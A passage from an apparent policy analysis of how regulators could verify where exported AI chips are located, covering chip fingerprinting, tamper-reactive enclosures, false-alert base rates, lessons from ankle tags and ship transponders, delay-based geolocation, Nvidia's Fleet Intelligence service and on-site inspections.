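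A smuggler wants the chip to keep working, so an attack that destroys it is less of a danger than one that copies or misuses the key and leaves the hardware intact. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated the attestation of commercial secure hardware, including products from Intel and AMD. Both companies responded that the products were not designed to stop such physical attacks. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, report that Nvidia's Confidential Compute technology is also not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access.

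The vendors' position is reasonable for the market they had in mind. A bank that rents computers from a large cloud provider mostly fears hackers and the provider's other customers. It can expect the provider not to take the servers apart, but a verifier can't expect the same of a chip's holder.

Separate keys for each chip would limit the damage from one extraction but might not make a large diversion uneconomic. If the equipment cost $100,000 and each chip then took $100 of labour, extracting 10,000 keys would cost $1.1 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the shipment's value. (These costs are an illustration, and nobody has published such a price for an AI chip.)

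### Recognising the chip itself

Fingerprinting could identify a chip without relying on a stored key. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the small differences affect how they run. Tee and Happel propose that the manufacturer measure each chip before selling it and that the verifier later ask for the same measurement again. A decoy with a copied key would fail unless it could also imitate the original chip's behaviour.

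Their program runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes. It makes many parts of the GPU race to read and increase the same counter. The number each part reads depends on when it reaches the counter, and the order differs slightly between GPUs. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into a fingerprint.

The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so the holder can't record an old one and reuse it. The manufacturer has to record the correct fingerprints for a supply of seeds before the chip leaves the factory.

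Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Eight of each ten runs served as the factory record, and the other two simulated later checks. Matching a single run to the closest record identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

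That is an impressive result for software on unmodified chips, but 24 is a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5 per cent accuracy, which would mean 150 errors in one check of 10,000 chips. With more chips, it is also more likely that two will look alike. A verifier's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to confirm one claimed identity rather than pick the closest of 10,000 records, but it also has to reject chips that are not in the records.

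Two other experiments support parts of the idea. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long different parts of a GPU took to reach its shared L2 cache. Two GPUs of the same model had almost identical averages, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but their internal patterns differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. The paper attributes the patterns to manufacturing variation and to which two of the chip's 144 processing blocks are switched off. That choice has only 10,296 possibilities, so it alone could not identify every chip in a large fleet.

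*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether such a pattern stays the same while a GPU is working hard. It barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.9998 between the first measurement and later ones in the same run. But the two GPUs tested were different products, so the experiment did not show that the method could distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

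Tee and Happel say researchers still need to find out whether their fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They also can't yet rule out that an attacker could simulate a chip or make the program run faster.

Speed is a particular problem because Tee and Happel want the fingerprint to serve as the timed answer in a delay-based check. One run takes about 2.9 seconds. Moving a chip from Johor to Hainan adds 20 milliseconds to the round trip through fibre, or 0.7 per cent of the running time. A holder who made the chip run 1 per cent faster could hide the move. Timing a quick signed reply separately doesn't solve this, because a decoy in Johor could use the copied key for the quick reply and forward the slow fingerprint request to the real chip in Hainan.

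The same weakness applies when the fingerprint accompanies a GPS fix. The fingerprint can show that the real chip took part in the exchange, but the chip may be far from the receiver. For remote checks, fingerprinting needs to become much faster, or its running time much more predictable.

Making the factory record also takes time. Using a new seed every day for five years requires 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed, recording the answers would occupy a chip for almost 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would reduce that to less than two hours.

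### Enclosures that react to tampering

The most direct way to keep the receiver, key and chip together is to put them in one box that reacts when somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart describe designs called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor supervises an AI chip inside a protective enclosure. The enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and then retrofitted to existing chips, though they say most of the verification methods they survey need years of research.

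AI servers are hard to enclose. An H200 can use about 700 watts, so a box around eight of them has to let out more than 5 kilowatts of heat, and every pipe or vent is an opening to protect. A metal casing, or a mesh of fine wires that detects drilling, also weakens satellite signals, so the antenna would probably have to stay outside, where the holder could still give it a replayed signal. The sensors also need a battery during shipping and storage. If the designer makes the enclosure treat a flat battery as an attack, a long delay in customs could ruin the shipment.

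The main objection to destructive enclosures is that some will go off by mistake. If each of the 1,250 servers in Johor had one, and one in a thousand triggered falsely each year, the operator would lose about ten chips a year, worth $300,000. Insurance could cover that, but enclosures of the same design can also fail together. In an installation worth $300 million, a cooling failure, an earthquake or a faulty software update might trigger hundreds of them in an afternoon.

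A dismissed employee, a competitor or a hostile government could also trigger the enclosures on purpose, without having to defeat the protection. A credible threat to do so might be enough to extort a large payment. More sensitive sensors would make secret tampering harder, but they would also make the enclosures easier to trigger, whether by accident or maliciously. O'Gara and colleagues consider robust anti-tamper techniques essential against attackers who may have the resources of a state, but list them among the problems that still need research.

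An enclosure could instead erase the attestation key and leave the chip working, so an honest operator would lose only the ability to report. An inspector could then visit, find out what happened and authorise a new key. Fingerprinting would be more useful here than in a remote check because it could confirm that the chip receiving the key was the one that left the factory. With the inspector present, a run time of 2.9 seconds would not be a problem.

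Erasing the key is a serious penalty for a holder who needs to keep sending acceptable reports, but it matters little to a shell company that is about to disappear, because the chips keep working without a key. Stopping them would require chips that work only if they can prove their identity.

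## Interpreting missing and suspicious reports

If a chip in Johor stops reporting, a verifier can't tell from the silence alone whether an antenna cable has failed or the chip has been moved to China. Metal racks block satellite signals to some chips with honest holders, so a dishonest holder can block the signal deliberately and blame the racks. Other signs of deception can also have innocent causes. A relayed signal makes the receiver's time run late, but so can a drifting clock. A request to register a new pair of receiver and chip may come from a holder who wants to separate the old pair, or from an operator whose receiver has broken.

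IAPS suggests that regulators look for chips that don't report at all, chips that have stopped reporting, chips whose location nobody can estimate accurately, and chips that report an infeasible location, such as the middle of the Pacific. These are reasonable leads, but chips whose owners follow the rules will turn up in all four groups. How much weight a verifier should give a missing or odd report depends on how often this happens with such chips.

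### How much silence proves

Suppose smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of a fleet and the diverted chips send no location reports. The chance that a chip with missing reports was diverted depends on how many of the other chips also fail to report.

| Honest chips that are silent | Chance that a silent chip is a diverted one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

A roof antenna that works almost every day improves security because it leaves the chip's holder without an excuse for missing reports, even though it does nothing to stop false signals.

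Waiting longer helps less than one might expect, because a chip often fails to report for the same reason each day. A chip at the back of a metal rack has the same poor reception every day, so it may fail to report for a hundred days in a row even if no one has tampered with it.

Comparing a chip with its own record makes more sense. A chip that reported on 99 of the last 100 days and then misses a week is more suspicious than one that has always reported one day in five. But an operator could let reception deteriorate for months before moving any chips, so the verifier shouldn't accept a poor record indefinitely. It could give the operator a month to repair bad reception, then stop accepting it as an explanation for missing reports.

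### What each response costs

The verifier can accept a missing or odd report, ask for stronger proof, or treat it as a violation. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chips in Johor, or 2 per cent, fail to report on an ordinary day.

Accepting missing reports places no burden on honest operators, but it also allows a dishonest one to sell 200 chips, worth $6 million at $30,000 each, and have them stop reporting. The verifier might notice that the same 200 chips are missing every day, but only if it tracks individual chips.

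Treating every gap as a violation would produce 73,000 accusations a year at this one site, where the example requirements allow 50 false alerts. The honest operator would have to answer them all or stop buying American chips. The policy's one real advantage is that a dishonest holder can no longer just unplug a cable and has to forge reports instead, which costs more and creates more chances to make a mistake. But a violation notice won't deter a short-lived shell company.

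Asking for stronger proof falls between the two. The proof could be a timed reply to a nearby server or, if that fails, an inspection. A timed reply takes an honest chip less than a second, while a chip in China can't answer a server near Johor quickly enough to pass. An inspection might cost $5,000, which is $25 a chip if one visit settles all 200 cases but far too expensive if each case needs its own. The request also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it, or a dishonest holder can keep delaying for as long as the verifier allows.

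### A gate with three outcomes

Ootani (2026), in *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification*, tested a system of this kind for phones and other connected devices. It gives each location report a score between 0 and 1, made up of five signals with different weights:

- whether the device has moved at a plausible speed (0.30);
- whether the claimed accuracy is suspiciously good, under 2 metres (0.10);
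- whether the recent history contains jumps at more than 100 metres per second (0.15);
- whether recent fixes scatter about as much as their claimed accuracy implies (0.25);
- whether the position agrees with nearby Wi-Fi or mobile networks (0.20).

By default, the system accepts a report that scores 0.7 or more, refuses one that scores below 0.3, and asks for stronger proof if the score is in between. Once a report has failed, a "session latch" blocks later reports in the same session until the device passes the stronger check or, after an outright refusal, starts a new session. Without the latch, a spoofer could make one suspicious jump to a false position and then get excellent scores by staying there.

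The default threshold is lenient. Because the largest weight is 0.30, any one of the five signals can fail completely and the report will still score at least 0.7. For example, the network check could show the device in the wrong city without stopping the report.

Ootani generated 4,000 artificial location histories to represent honest walking, driving, train travel and standing still, and 6,000 to represent six kinds of spoofing. Ootani used them to compare the three-way gate with a simple one that refuses everything below the upper threshold.

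| Upper threshold | Spoofed histories accepted by either gate | Honest histories refused by the simple gate | Honest histories refused by the three-way gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 11.4% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 1.43% | 0% |

The last column shows zeros because Ootani assumed a second check that every honest user passes and every spoofer fails. Ootani didn't build a working one, and describes the results as upper bounds. If one honest user in ten failed the second check, the strictest setting would refuse about 0.14 per cent of honest histories. The scoring accepts 9 per cent of spoofed histories outright, and the second check can't stop those. If one spoofer in ten passed the second check, the share accepted could rise to about 18 per cent.

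A small test with a real phone supports the latch but raises a doubt about the stricter thresholds. When the phone appeared to jump from Tokyo to Miami, the gate blocked all 31 later fixes. A false position only 550 metres from the true one passed at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.9 all 60 scored fixes went to the second check. However, each of the two honest recordings contained a fix that scored 0.88, so at 0.9 the latch would have sent both of them to the second check as well.

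The scoring would help less with AI chips. A server that starts up under a false signal shows no jump and stays as still as one receiving a true signal. Its holder also owns the nearby Wi-Fi routers. Ootani accepts that an attacker who controls the satellite, network and sensor inputs can evade all five signals, and sees the gate as useful against such an attacker because it forces a stronger check. That check is therefore indispensable. A device that can't perform it is refused, and for such devices Ootani recommends a threshold of 0.8 or lower, which let through a third of the spoofed histories.

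### Why most alerts may be false

In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, slightly more than half of the alerts were false, although the system flagged only 1 per cent of the honest chips. The proportion gets much worse if it flags more of them. Suppose the fleet now has one million chips, and that smugglers have again diverted 1 per cent, of which the system flags 90 per cent. If *p* is the share of chips diverted, *d* the share of those that the system flags, and *f* the share of honest chips it flags, the share of alerts that are true is

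p·d ÷ [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

| Honest chips flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

The system detects the same number of diverted chips in both rows, but in the second row an investigator has to check more than six alerts to find one. Poor indoor reception could easily raise the rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

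The share of alerts that are true depends just as much on who holds the chips. Suppose the detector and its 1 per cent false-alert rate stay the same. If 10 per cent of the chips sold through newly founded distributors had gone astray, about 91 per cent of the alerts about those chips would be true. For chips held by established cloud companies, the figure would be about 8 per cent if one in a thousand had gone astray. A verifier can reasonably send an inspector at once in the first case and make a phone call in the second.

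A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it also flags 90 per cent of diverted chips and 1 per cent of honest ones, it cuts the 9,900 false alerts in the first row to 99, and almost 99 per cent of the remaining alerts are true. However, it also clears 900 diverted chips that the first check had caught. Another satellite fix from the same receiver isn't an independent check, because whatever disturbed the first fix will probably disturb the next.

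### Counting sites instead of chips

The 9,900 false alerts in the example could come from 9,900 separate faults or from a single shared fault. If the million chips are spread across 100 sites of 10,000, independent faults would produce about 100 false alerts at each site. A broken cable from a shared roof antenna could produce 10,000 false alerts at one site and none at the other 99. The false-alert rate is about the same in both cases, but the second needs only one repair.

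If each of 10,000 chips at a site had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the number of failures would almost always be between 70 and 130, so 500 would be clear evidence to the verifier that something unusual had happened. If the chips share equipment, however, a single failed splitter may explain all 500.

Statisticians describe such dependence with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the chips fail independently and 1 if they all fail together. For estimating a failure rate, *n* chips at one site are worth only

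n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With 10,000 chips and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. A trial at one large data centre therefore says little about reception at the next, however many chips took part.

It makes sense to count alerts about missing reports by site. The verifier can open one case for the site and check which chips are affected. If every chip on one antenna has lost its fix but still answers over the network, the antenna is the likely cause. If chips on separate antennas stop answering at the same moment, the site may have lost its power or internet connection, or someone may have taken the chips away in a lorry. If a single chip goes silent while the 99 others on its antenna report normally, the shared equipment is evidently working, so either something is wrong with that chip's own connection or somebody has removed it.

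A dishonest holder could exploit grouping by causing an outage in the whole hall and removing 50 chips while it lasts. The verifier should therefore clear each chip individually, and only after it has reported again or the operator has accounted for it. IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. That would catch cases where one distributor's chips go silent at several sites but no single site loses enough to attract attention.

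### Evidence from ankle tags

Courts and prison services have for years used GPS ankle tags on people who may want to evade monitoring. Like chips, the tags lose their signal indoors, and someone has to decide what each alert means.

The largest official count comes from *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, of tags on people awaiting federal trial. The system generated 1.1 million alerts for the 43,989 people tagged from 2018 to 2022, about 25 per person, yet 98 per cent of those people never absconded. Of 79 chief officers asked about the past year, 54 said poor GPS signals were a moderate or extreme challenge, and 68 said the same of poor mobile phone coverage. Some wearers also appeared to have left their permitted area when they hadn't.

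Examining the equipment often didn't reveal the cause of the problem. Officials and the contractor told GAO that returned tags usually worked perfectly, and that the surroundings or faulty installation had caused the problem. The contractor put the failure rate for returned GPS equipment at only 3.6 per cent. So if an inspector in Johor finds a working receiver, that doesn't prove the operator lied about the signal.

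The tags also shut down at the same time across one state, after freezing weather damaged the electricity grid and people couldn't charge them. Officers in one district had to visit the wearers in person, and the district bought the officers power packs for charging devices.

GAO's main criticism was that the courts didn't know why their alerts occurred. Officers described causes in free text, so nobody could count them. GAO recommended a field with fixed categories, including one for "unknown". A chip verifier needs such a field from the first day. How much silence counts as evidence depends on how often honest chips go silent, and the verifier can learn that rate only from a record of causes.

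In Mississippi, electronic monitoring of offenders produced too many alerts for the staff to handle. PEER Committee's *A Review of Electronic Monitoring Oversight by the Mississippi Department of Corrections* (2023), an audit for the state legislature, examined 41,467 alerts from the last three months of 2022. About 73 per cent concerned people entering or leaving places without approval, 25 per cent concerned people whom officers could not locate for at least 24 hours, and 3 per cent concerned tampering. Each officer received 658 alerts on average, or about seven a day. The monitoring company's database recorded a response to only 15 per cent of them, though the PEER Committee points out that officers may have dealt with more without recording it. Officers took 56 minutes on average to close an alert, while the department's standard was to respond within 20.

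A legislator had asked for the audit after a man under house arrest robbed a shop and the cashier died. Officials suspected that his tag was uncharged or had never been activated. Mississippi had about 1,700 people on tags in an average month, and roughly 25 of these alerts per person in three months. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in Johor would produce almost 250,000 alerts a quarter.

Frequent false alerts could also make officers complacent about real ones, Armstrong and Freeman (2011) warned in *Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered By Sex Offenders*. They found that alerts without a violation took up a significant share of an Arizona probation department's resources. The study followed 154 people for two and a half years, according to *Gaylene Armstrong*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of its lead author. Real violations were more likely to involve tampering,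 such as cutting the strap, after which the tag could no longer show where the person was.

Treating alerts as violations has harmed tag wearers whose equipment was at fault. A review by the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism, published by Urban Milwaukee, counted 52 arrest warrants from the state's monitoring centre. In 13 of those cases, a quarter of the total, the wearer's equipment was having technical problems at around the same time. That doesn't prove those wearers were innocent. A jamming alarm may not indicate an attack either. The State of Oklahoma defines its tags' phone-jamming alarm as a response to any interfering signal, "whether intentional or not".

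False alerts aren't always the majority. In *The Department of Criminal Justice's and Board of Pardons and Paroles' Processes* (2023), the Texas State Auditor's Office checked 530 alerts from 26 parolees with radio tags that detect when someone leaves home, and judged 329 (62 per cent) to be violations. At least 13 of the 26 had evaded supervision after a warrant was issued, so this was a much riskier group than the federal defendants. The department had no record of investigating 97 of the alerts.

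Chips should be easier to monitor than people on tags in some ways and harder in others. An installed chip stays put, while people go in and out of buildings all day, so the chip's reception should be steadier and a gap in its reports should mean more. A data centre also has engineers who can repair a fault within hours. However, most people on tags turn up for their court dates, and officers can go and find the others, whereas a diverted chip never has to appear anywhere. A chip smuggler could also easily afford to forge a satellite signal, which few people on tags could do. The audits are therefore useful evidence about false alerts and workload, but they provide almost no evidence about how many false positions would go unnoticed.

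### Ships that stop reporting

Fishing vessels are a closer comparison to chips because a company with money at stake controls the transmitter. Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position so that other ships can avoid them, but a crew can switch it off.

*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3.7 billion AIS messages sent by fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. The researchers used rules to separate gaps that the crew had probably caused from those due to poor satellite coverage or technical faults. More than 50 nautical miles from shore, they found 55,368 suspected cases of deliberate disabling, which hid between 3.2 and 6.0 per cent of the vessels' activity. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap.

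More than 40 per cent of the vessels in those waters had switched off their transponders at least once, so treating every gap as a crime would have implicated a large part of the fleet. Many probably had lawful reasons. Tuna boats off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea seem to have been hiding from pirates. American trawlers off Alaska were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. They switched off in one of the world's most closely managed fisheries, where the authorities could still track them through a separate government system that competitors can't see. Data-centre operators might similarly want to conceal how many chips they have, or where they keep them.

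The circumstances of a gap were more informative than the gap itself. Vessels most often disabled their AIS near waiting refrigerated cargo ships, which could take on illegal catches at sea, and near the edges of national fishing zones. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing there illegally. Another vessel turned off its own transmitter but left one running on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a cargo ship. Welch and colleagues couldn't confirm which of the 55,368 cases were illegal, so the share of correct alerts is unknown. According to UC Santa Cruz (2022), the data now arrive in real time, and authorities can use them to decide which vessels to inspect.

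A chip verifier could look for similar circumstances, such as silence that begins soon after delivery, just before an inspection or when a site changes hands. But AIS is a weak model for a legal duty to report. Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* notes that AIS began as a safety system, not a means of surveillance. Crews can often switch it off legally, so honest gaps should be rarer if chips had to report by law. Researchers also know roughly how well satellites receive AIS in each part of the open ocean, but they have no comparable data on reception inside data halls. And fishing vessels usually reappear, so researchers can see where they were before and after a gap, whereas a smuggler has no reason to switch a chip's reports back on.

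### What to do with four kinds of report

The table applies this evidence to the 10,000 chips in Johor. The deadlines are illustrative. They give an honest operator time to find a fault, but still let the verifier learn of a large diversion within seven days. Before opening a case, the verifier should group affected chips by site and shared equipment.

The verifier should also limit the total number of missed days, since a chip that reports once every six days would never miss seven in a row. It might allow ten missed days in any 60. A sudden movement should stay flagged even after reports return to normal, as with Ootani's latch. After a tamper alarm, a signed reply is poor evidence even if it arrives quickly, because someone may have copied the key.

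| What the verifier sees | Possible innocent causes | Possible dishonest causes | First response | When to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Weak signal, broken antenna, power or network failure, chip in storage | Blocked signal, diverted chip | Compare with neighbouring chips on day one; ask for a timed reply by day three | No satisfactory reply by day five, or chips still missing after an outage ends |
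| Implausible position, such as the open sea | Regional spoofing, reflected signals, software error | Badly made false signal | Compare with other sites nearby; ask for a timed reply within a day | Only one holder's chips are affected and nobody can explain why, or the timed reply is too slow |
| Sudden movement | Announced move, relocated antenna, local interference | Diversion in progress, start of a false signal | Treat later reports as unconfirmed; ask for a timed reply and an explanation within a day | The move was unannounced and the chip fails the timed check, or the new site is unlicensed |
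| Tamper alarm | Repair, flat battery, faulty sensor | Removal of the receiver, extraction of the key | Stop relying on the affected key; ask for maintenance records the same day | Always, before authorising a new key; within two days if several servers are affected or no repair was on record |

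## Checking the report against independent evidence

When a chip in Johor stops reporting or reports an odd position, the verifier needs a second piece of evidence that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first. The main options are timed replies from the chip, the chip maker's monitoring software, ownership records, and in-person inspections.

### What a timed reply proves

Timed replies don't use satellites, so a spoofer on the roof has no effect on them. The chip exchanges signed messages with a landmark, a server at a known location. Since light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, a message that takes *T* milliseconds to travel one way limits the chip's distance from the landmark, in kilometres, to

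D = 200 × T

A one-way time of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the landmark. The landmark times the round trip and halves it, so that it doesn't have to rely on the chip's clock. The resulting distance limit holds even if one direction was slower than the other, because a chip beyond that limit would need longer for the whole trip.

Real messages seldom travel that fast, so a slow reply is poor evidence that a chip is far away, although a quick one is good evidence that it is near. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm twice and covered 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

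A dishonest holder can always delay a reply, which widens the area where the chip might be but can never make a distant chip look close. Added delay is more dangerous when the verifier uses several landmarks to estimate the chip's most likely position, because the holder can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues from 2010 in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit, after which the verifier treats the location as unconfirmed, whatever the reason for the delay.

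### Faster links and a stricter limit

A holder can also try to speed up replies by leasing dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that a company can use for its own traffic, avoiding the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a strand from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which anyone hiding a large shipment could afford.

Light moves no faster in dark fibre than in other ordinary fibre, so the formula above still holds for it. But leasing dark fibre does defeat methods that subtract typical internet delays to get a smaller circle. Radio and laser links can carry a message farther than the formula allows, though converting it from one medium to another takes some time.

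A verifier who is worried about such links can replace 200 in the formula with 300, the speed of light in a vacuum, which no link can exceed. But this makes every circle 50% wider, so more honest chips fail to show that they are outside forbidden territory. After informal experiments with real connection times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases, though the true rate would depend heavily on where the landmarks were.

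A nearby landmark makes the stricter rule easier to meet. Under that rule, a round trip must take no more than 3.3 milliseconds, instead of 5, to show that a chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Johor might be 30 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore, and a signal takes 0.3 milliseconds to travel the 60 kilometres of fibre there and back. Even with detours and slow equipment, a chip that really is in Johor should usually meet the 3.3-millisecond limit.

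### The Tokyo and Shanghai example

IAPS illustrates the method with a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a restricted company in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka in both cases. The times are averages from real connections between data centres, and the last column adds the stricter limit.

| Chip's true location | One-way time to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
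|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

IAPS concludes that it is implausible that the first chip is in China, but that the second could be there and warrants an investigation. China's nearest territory, a corner of Jilin province, is roughly 960 kilometres from Osaka, so the first chip's circle misses it by only a few tens of kilometres. Parts of North Korea fall inside the circle, though IAPS thinks a chip there could hardly reply so fast over the country's poor connections.

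If we assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the honest chip in Tokyo fails the check. The circle of its possible locations around Osaka grows to a radius of 1,400 kilometres, which includes Shanghai, about 1,365 kilometres from Osaka.

A chip in Shanghai falsely reporting that it is in Tokyo would have difficulty matching Tokyo's time, even under the looser rule. The limit is 4.665 milliseconds, but a perfectly straight fibre would need 6.8, and a relay through a satellite 550 kilometres up, midway between the two cities, would need about 6. The fibre-speed rule is therefore more robust here than its theoretical weakness suggests. Adding a landmark in Tokyo, which IAPS left out for the sake of the exercise, would remove most of the difficulty.

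### What the landmarks cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmarks would cover the world, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million for the chips' firmware. Even the highest landmark estimate is only $12.50 per chip a year for a fleet of one million, so cost is not a strong objection.

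The landmarks also need protection, because someone who breaks into one can make it record false times without interfering with the network between it and the chip. In work by Jiang and colleagues that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres. If the verifier relies on a single nearby landmark, an attacker needs to control only that one. IAPS suggests keeping landmarks out of hostile governments' physical reach and removing any software they don't need.

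### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built a version of this check. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company could estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide, which relayed the report, the accuracy was similar to that of an IP address lookup. Nvidia told Wccftech that the technology, which it had demonstrated privately, indicated the country where a chip was operating.

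Nvidia's own post that month was less specific. The company described an optional service that customers install to monitor their chips and denied that the chips contained tracking hardware or kill switches, but it did not explain how the service would locate anything.

The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. By early November, new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol to gain official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The article added that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

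Accounts of that announcement differ on who would do the checking. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia would verify the chips' identities and locations during government inspections. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that customers would use the software to show the inspectors what they have and where. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not specify how it would verify location during an audit.

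### What the customer's machine sends

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server. *Usage*, Nvidia's manual for the agent, lists the machine details the agent can read, including the hardware, the driver and operating system versions, the network interfaces and an identification number. The agent also sends measurements such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service.

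On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service adds attestation, in which the chip signs measurements of its own configuration and Nvidia compares them with the expected values every day or on demand. The service also supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation, so a verifier has weaker evidence of which hardware is responding.

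The manuals describe location mainly as a label called a "compute zone". An older guide, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, defines a zone as a group of machines in similar places, such as one data centre, state or country. The operator can enter the zone when enrolling a machine and later overwrite or clear it. If the operator enters nothing, the machine appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. A holder who moved servers from Johor to Shenzhen could leave the old label in place.

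The service may also hold a measured location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention separate data fields for the location of a machine and of its zone, but do not explain how the service fills them in. The fields could contain an estimate from timed replies, a position derived from the operator's label, or something else. A regulator would have to find out which before treating them as independent evidence. The release notes also announce inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature, which would show that Nvidia issued the report but not that the operator's label is correct.

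Nvidia's launch posts, release notes and usage manual give no figure for location accuracy and cite no outside test of it. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful prototype of delay-based verification on H100 chips, though they call the prototype rudimentary. The prototype supports the basic idea, but it doesn't show how well Nvidia's software works or how that software would perform against an operator trying to cheat.

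Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can inspect it. This helps an honest customer who wants to know what data the agent sends. It gives the verifier less assurance, since an operator with full control of the server could run an altered copy. The operator can also withdraw a machine from the service with one command, which stops it from sending data. The verifier would notice this but would still have to find the chip.

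A verifier also has to consider that Nvidia sells the chips. Shortly before the November requirement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected chip diversion. He said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A regulator would want to be able to repeat the count without relying on Nvidia, whether or not it was right.

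### Records of who has which chip

A count is useful only if the verifier knows what the total should be. The registry that IAPS proposes would supply that total, and would also make it harder to cheat a check based on timed replies. A holder who hides a chip by adding delay needs it to be registered within a few hundred kilometres of its real location. It would be easy to hide a chip in Kaliningrad that was registered in Gdansk, but a chip in South Africa that was registered in Canada would need a suspiciously long delay.

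American records are not yet good enough to check chips' location reports against. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald explain that these show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are on the site today. Operators that BIS has approved as Data Center Validated End Users must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and BIS could extend that duty to other operators. A registry that also covered resales abroad would need help from foreign companies and governments, some of which might refuse.

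Auditors could check the records by following a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse logs. This check doesn't depend on satellites or the chip's key, but documents can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low and expect it to work only against chip holders with low to moderate sophistication.

### Inspections and the Super Micro case

An inspector on site can compare serial numbers with the registry and see whether the chips are there. Even without a complete registry, the inspector may find that a building is far too small to hold all the chips its owner has bought.

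A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceive inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the conspirators set up non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

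Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, a March indictment that also involves replica servers. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks. No court has established these allegations, but they give some idea of how much trouble a holder might go to when this much money is at stake.

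Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted beforehand, look for tampered labels, and make sure that the equipment works. To catch a fake chip with a convincing label, the inspector could choose a server at random, have the staff switch it on, and give it a task that only a real AI chip could finish in the time allowed.

The inspector doesn't have to test everything. If a fraction *q* of the chips are missing or fake, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with a probability of about

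1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

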